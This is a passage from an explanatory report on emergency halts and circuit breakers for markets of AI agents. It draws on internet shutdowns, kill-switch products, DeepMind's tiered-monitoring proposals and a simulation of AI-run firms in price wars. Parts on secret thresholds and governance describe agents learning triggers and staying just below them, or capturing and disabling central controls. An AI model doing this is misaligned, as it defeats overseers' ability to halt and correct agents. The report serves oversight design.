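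Iran's January protests subsided, but security forces killed thousands of people during the same weeks, so it is impossible to tell how much the blackout contributed. The government justified the second shutdown on national security grounds, but Madory cites the researcher Sara Bazoobandi, who argues that the shutdown did not meaningfully limit the attackers' military abilities. Selling unrestricted access to businesses also weakened the claim that cyber defence required cutting everyone else off.

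These findings about protest don't help much in predicting whether a shutdown would stop agents from trading, because people can protest without the internet, while agents need it to place online orders. The findings are more relevant to how people would react to a shutdown. Owners who lose contact with their agents during a panic may rush to sell or stockpile by other means, especially if nobody tells them why trading has stopped.

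### Restarting a market of agents

A halt might stop an agent after it has bought a load of fish but before it has booked the refrigerated truck to collect it. Another agent might reorder oxygen for patients at home when they have only a day's supply left. A 15-minute halt would rarely matter in either case, but an overnight halt could spoil the fish and endanger the patients. The patients' carers might not know that an agent placed the orders.

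When trade resumes, the agents' delayed orders arrive along with the new ones. Suppose sellers normally receive 100 orders a second and can handle 150. A 15-minute halt leaves 90,000 orders waiting. The sellers can work through only 50 of these a second while keeping up with new orders, so the queue takes 30 minutes to clear. If they could handle only 110 orders a second, clearing the queue would take two and a half hours.

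Retries would make the queue longer. On May 5, 2026, faulty digital signatures made many German websites unreachable, and Ohlsen reports that worldwide lookups of .de addresses rose because software kept retrying. Similar queues delayed Amazon's recovery from its cloud outage in October 2025. Agents could avoid this by waiting a random time before they resume and by cancelling orders that no longer make sense. Short-lived x402 authorizations would also help, because they would expire during the halt and the agent would have to request a new price before buying.

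Iran restored internet access unevenly. Traffic returned briefly on January 21 and 25 before it recovered for longer. When access resumed on May 26, 91.6% of web requests came from Tehran, according to Cloudflare (2026). In a market of agents, the agents that reconnected first could buy scarce goods before the others returned. Stock exchanges prevent this with reopening auctions, but thousands of separate online sellers have no shared auction.

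### Limits on the switch

A government can use the power to stop everything for many purposes besides the one that justified it. Iran's government used the same gateway against protesters in January and during a war in March, then made access something it could sell or grant to supporters. Payande warns that emergency controls like these may outlast the emergency. A government that could pause all trade between agents could likewise use the pause to punish a critic's business, or let a favoured company keep trading while its competitors waited.

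The most obvious remedy is to exempt essential services. This can keep hospitals and payment systems running, but somebody has to choose who qualifies. Madory says exemptions can also prolong a shutdown, because businesses that regain access have less reason to press for its end. For agents, exempting a type of purchase, such as medicine, would be fairer than exempting named companies, but owners would then have a reason to mislabel other orders as exempt.

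Some governments limit a shutdown to particular networks or hours. In 2022, Iran cut only mobile internet, at night, for roughly 100 hours in total. Sudan imposed ten shutdowns of about three and a half hours each in April 2026 to prevent cheating in school exams, and Iraq imposed three of about 90 minutes in June. Fixed hours let people plan around a cut, but exam shutdowns still cut off all other users to stop a few students who might cheat.

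Governments can easily extend an internet shutdown past a legal time limit by issuing a new order when the old one expires. India's rules allow this, although since 2020 they have limited each order to 15 days and required a committee to review it. India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that indefinite shutdowns were illegal and that governments must publish their orders, but Kashmir did not regain fast mobile internet until February 2021, 18 months after the government cut it off.

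Outside review usually comes too late. In 2016, the UN Human Rights Council condemned shutdowns that violate human rights law (Internet Society, 2026), but its resolutions do not bind governments. A West African regional court ruled in 2020 that Togo's 2017 shutdowns were illegal. An Egyptian court fined Mubarak and two of his ministers about $90 million in 2011 for the blackout, but a higher court cancelled the fine in 2018. No court could review a 15-minute halt before it ended, so any effective limits on who may trigger one and how long it may last would have to be set beforehand.

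## Proposals for a halt that spans several operators

Researchers have begun to propose circuit breakers for markets of AI agents, ranging from a hold on one account to a pause across a whole market. At the lowest level, companies can already buy a switch that halts their own agents.

### Switches inside one company

On November 3, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched an AI Kill Switch for businesses that run agents. It works through an AI gateway, a server that carries an agent's requests to its model, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). An administrator can set the gateway to block those requests. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agent's software then keeps running but can't act.

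Subin (2026), in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, reports that an executive at CrowdStrike compared its AI kill switch to a circuit breaker. But a person has to decide when to cut an agent off and when to reinstate it, so "kill switch" is the more accurate name. Subin also reports that the product can cut an agent off from the company's network, whereas EconoTimes describes a narrower product, with controls over computers, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers still in development. If EconoTimes is right, an agent that reaches its model without using the gateway would keep running. CrowdStrike (2026) calls the switch a foundation for coordinated containment, but this means coordination across its own Falcon platform.

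Other companies offer milder controls. Microsoft reduces what an agent may do as the risk rises, and Cisco screens each request. But in a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals cited by PYMNTS, only 11% worked at organizations that automatically block an agent that oversteps, though 65% reported an incident involving an agent in the past year. In a panic involving thousands of companies' agents, most companies would have to wait for an employee to notice.

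### Automatic tiers, holds and delays

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a circuit breaker that acts automatically and becomes stricter as the danger grows. Their main worry is that many limited agents working together could develop general intelligence without anyone noticing. The circuit breaker would monitor for a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast.

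The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit request rates for particular fast-moving agents or one part of the market. The strictest would pause all "non-essential" agent activity, a term the paper does not define. *Virtual Agent Economies*, the earlier paper by Tomašev and colleagues, adds temporary holds. Monitoring software would flag unusual activity, and a second automated system could hold the account or transaction while it gathered evidence. Human experts would review only the hardest cases.

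Reid and colleagues propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, an idea they credit to Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents*. In their example, agents are shopping for insurance or energy, and a crowd of them switches to a supplier that has cut its price slightly. The supplier then raises its price, so the crowd moves to the next cheapest supplier, which also raises its price. With a delay of an hour, suppliers could see the crowd coming and adjust before it arrived. The delay applies all the time, so it needs no trigger, but it also slows urgent purchases.

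| What the measure covers | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| One company's agent | It loses access to its model | The company's staff |
| One account or transaction | A temporary hold | Software, then human reviewers in hard cases |
| Fast agents or one part of a market | Higher costs or fewer requests | Software run by the market's operator |
| Every purchase | A fixed delay, at all times | The market's operator |
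| The whole market | A pause on non-essential activity | All operators together |

DeepMind's design assumes a "sandbox", a market that connects to the open internet and ordinary finance only through monitored gateways. A central directory would link every agent to a verified legal owner. Whoever ran this market could halt it much as an exchange halts trading. But Tomašev and colleagues concede that the market's value comes from its outside connections, and that problems can spread through any of them. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they expect an open, unplanned market to emerge unless somebody intervenes. They recommend supervised trials on small tasks, such as running a university's energy grid or a city's delivery robots. These trials would also be an easy way to test a halt.

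Reid and colleagues conclude that in an open market, no single operator can stop a cascade that spreads through shared infrastructure. They consider the separate parts of a solution well understood. Stock markets have circuit breakers, software registries can return to an earlier version, and emergency teams coordinate the response to cyberattacks. But there is no mechanism for using these tools across platforms, and no standards body has brought the operators together to build one. They argue that doing so would be much easier now than after large numbers of agents have started trading.

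### A price war among simulated sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), a paper from Princeton University, simulates the kind of trouble that such a halt might have to stop. AI models ran five firms that sold the same product to 50 simulated consumers for 365 days. Each firm started with $500. Every day it saw some of its competitors' prices from the day before, then set its own price and decided how much stock to buy at $1 a unit. It also paid $2 a day in overheads and a 5% tax on its cash. About 30 consumers a day came to buy, and each compared a few firms and chose the cheapest. A firm that ran out of money left the market for good.

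The table shows the results when each consumer compared three firms. Each row combines three runs, or 15 firms in all.

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and most of them failed. The survivors then charged more than three times what the product cost them. The GPT firms followed a similar pattern, while the Claude firms settled on a price that kept them all in business. All the firms had the same rules, so the difference came from the model. In a real market, a flaw like Gemini's could affect every seller that used the same model.

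Karten and colleagues then told some of the firms never to sell below cost. This helped when each consumer looked at only one firm. When consumers compared three, more than 80% of Gemini firms still failed when three of the five had this instruction, and the rate fell to 7% only when all five had it. When consumers compared all five firms, more than 65% failed whichever model ran them, even if every firm had the instruction. People seldom check every shop, but shopping agents easily could, so price wars might become more common as these agents spread.

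Training a small model specifically to keep the market stable worked better. In shorter simulations, the survival rate of the model's ordinary competitors rose from zero to 68%.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often real sellers would fail. Each setting had only three runs, all three companies have since released newer models, and the simulated market sold a single product. The tax is also severe. The paper's formula applies it every day, so a firm that otherwise broke even would lose half its cash in two weeks.

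### What a halt would do to the price war

*Agent Bazaar* did not test a halt, but a made-up example can show how one might work. Five agents sell the same phone charger on three online marketplaces. Each charger costs them $1, and they start at $2. Every minute they all cut their prices by 5% to keep up with one another, so after *n* minutes the price is $2 × 0.95ⁿ. It drops below cost in the 14th minute and reaches 26 cents after 40 minutes.

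Now suppose the marketplaces share a circuit breaker with two tiers. A 20% fall within ten minutes triggers the first, which limits each seller to one price change every ten minutes. The first tier starts in the fifth minute, when the price is $1.55. It would take nine more cuts to bring the price below cost, and these now take 90 minutes instead of nine. If the price falls 40% from where it started, the second tier pauses all sales of the charger for 15 minutes. That would happen at $1.20, 50 minutes after the first tier began, while the sellers were still covering their costs.

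All three marketplaces have to take part. If only one did, the agents would continue the price war on the other two, and buyers would follow the lower prices.

The pause also doesn't change the agents' behaviour. When sales resume, they start cutting prices again from $1.20 unless somebody has used the time to give them new instructions. In the Gemini simulations, instructing three of the five sellers wasn't enough, so nearly all the owners might have to respond. Many of them would be asleep or busy, which makes the slower first tier at least as useful as the pause.

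It is also unclear whether anyone should stop a price war. Shoppers gain from cheap chargers, at least until most sellers have failed and the survivors raise their prices. A circuit breaker triggered only by prices could not distinguish a ruinous price war from an ordinary clearance sale.

### The cost of a slow response

Some harm grows faster the longer it continues, because each agent's mistake prompts others. Harm that doubled every five minutes would double eight times in 40 minutes, becoming 256 times as large. Forty minutes is a realistic human response time, since Tether's first large freeze came 37 minutes after the main sweep of Binance's wallet.

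| Time to respond | Growth if harm doubles every 5 minutes | Growth if harm doubles every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.15 times | 1.07 times |
| 10 minutes | 4 times | 2 times |
| 20 minutes | 16 times | 4 times |
| 40 minutes | 256 times | 16 times |

The last column shows the value of a compulsory delay. If the delay made agents react to one another half as fast, people who took 40 minutes to respond would do as well as people who took 20 minutes without it.

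A fast response also leaves time to wait for better evidence. The harm when trading stops equals the harm that triggered the halt, multiplied by its growth during the response. A system that responds in one minute could therefore set its harm threshold about 220 times as high as one that takes 40 minutes, and the harm when trading stops would be no greater. The higher threshold would avoid many false alarms.

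Harm stops doubling when the agents run out of money or goods to buy, but that may be too late to help. If the agents have $1 million between them and have wasted $10,000 when the alarm sounds, they will have wasted the rest 33 minutes later.

### Using two chokepoints together

Operators at different chokepoints could catch some of what the others miss. Suppose a fault causes 10,000 unwanted purchases, and a halt by model providers and a halt on payments would each miss 30% of them. If the two gaps are independent, the payment halt would miss 30% of the 3,000 purchases that got past the model providers, leaving 900, or 9% of the total.

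The result depends on how much the gaps overlap. If half of the purchases that escape one halt also escape the other, 1,500 get through. If both halts miss exactly the same purchases, 3,000 get through and the second halt stops no additional purchases.

A halt that covers both models and payments may miss few ordinary users. Model providers cannot stop an open-weight model that someone runs at home, but the agent probably pays in USDC, which Circle can block. An agent that shops with a stored credit card can avoid a halt on agent tokens, but it probably depends on a rented model. An owner who wants to avoid all control will choose a model and a means of payment that nobody can cut off, so the combined halt would work better against accidents than against people who had prepared for it.

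If the payment companies act ten minutes after the model providers, agents with their own models can keep buying for those ten minutes. Using two chokepoints also harms two sets of bystanders.

### False alarms and secret thresholds

Even a very accurate alarm can cause too many unnecessary halts if it checks the market constantly. A system that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it raised a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, it would cause about five unnecessary halts a year. If a real panic occurred once a year, about five of every six halts would be mistakes.

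Requiring two measures to agree before a halt would reduce false alarms. Suppose the system monitors both the number of transactions and the price of computing power, and each gives a false signal once in 1,000 checks. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong at once only once in a million checks, or about once every two years at one check a minute. In practice, a busy shopping day might raise both. Growth could also cause false alarms. Agents' orders on Forter's network grew so much in a year that a threshold based on the 2025 peak season would have been useless in 2026.

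The tiers make a false alarm less disruptive. If the first response is a small fee or a lower request rate, the operators can check whether the alarm is real before stopping anything. *Distributional AGI Safety* also calls for a safe way to resume activity after an unjustified halt.

Tomašev and colleagues want the exact triggers kept secret and changed over time. They expect capable agents to learn a fixed threshold and stay just below it, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. Reid and colleagues agree that participants should not know the triggers. Secrecy could also weaken the magnet effect, since agents can't race towards a threshold they don't know.

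But when fees suddenly rise in the first tier, agents can infer that a full pause may be near. An agent that needs supplies for tomorrow then has a reason to order them now, and thousands of agents doing so would produce the jump in transactions that triggers the pause. Raising the fee steeply for extra orders might discourage this, but people with a genuine emergency would also pay more.

Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect, because outsiders who don't know the threshold can't tell whether the operator followed the rule or stopped the market to help a friend. The operator could give the threshold to an independent auditor beforehand and publish it after each halt. It would then have to choose a new threshold, because the agents would know the old one.

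### Who stops the market and who restarts it

Even with an automatic trigger, people must choose the threshold, deal with mistakes and restart trading. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving several independent bodies the power to investigate and intervene. They also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central controls and disable them or use them as a weapon. Dividing the power among several bodies reduces this risk but slows decisions, so it suits the restart better than the halt. The central bank that Denton suggests would cover payments but not models or cloud hosts.

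DeepMind's proposal would let trading resume fully once investigators had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it, but it sets no deadline. If the investigators couldn't work out what had happened, the pause could last for days, and a cautious official might prefer that to being blamed for a second panic. A pause that expired automatically, like Lido's, would put the burden on those who wanted to keep the market closed.

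The operators would also need to agree on a restart order. If payment companies reopened before model providers, purchases that agents had approved before the halt could go through at old prices while the agents had no model to reconsider them. Reopening model providers first would let the agents cancel orders that no longer made sense before any money moved.

Agents that hire other agents complicate both steps. If a company stops its purchasing agent, a research agent that the purchasing agent hired from another firm could keep buying data at the company's expense. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track every task that one agent passes to another. This is feasible inside a sandbox, where one operator keeps the records, but on the open internet each company would see only its own part of the chain.

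### Legal cover and competition law

A company that joins a halt will interrupt the business of customers who have done nothing wrong. A florist that lost its Valentine's Day orders might sue the marketplace that paused them. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection the operator would have. A marketplace's contract with its sellers could permit halts, so that every seller accepted the risk on joining. This would not protect the operator against people who hadn't signed the contract, such as someone whose flowers never arrived.

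New laws might require that AI systems can be halted without specifying when to halt them. Subin reports that members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bipartisan bill in the summer of 2026 that would require AI companies to build shutdown capabilities into their models. Critics reply that an emergency stop is too complicated to implement across many systems and data centres.

Competition law is a further problem because the companies that would have to act together are often rivals. An agreement among model providers to refuse customers at the same time could look like a boycott. In the charger example, sellers who jointly stopped a price war would be keeping prices up, which is much the same as price fixing.

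A 15-minute pause would restrict competition far less than a lasting agreement, but the companies' lawyers may still be wary of arranging a pause privately. A halt required by law or by a regulator would be safer for the companies, because they would be following a rule instead of making a deal with competitors. An independent body could also run the alarm. It would collect prices and transaction counts from each company and send back only the instruction to slow down or stop, so rivals would never see one another's data.
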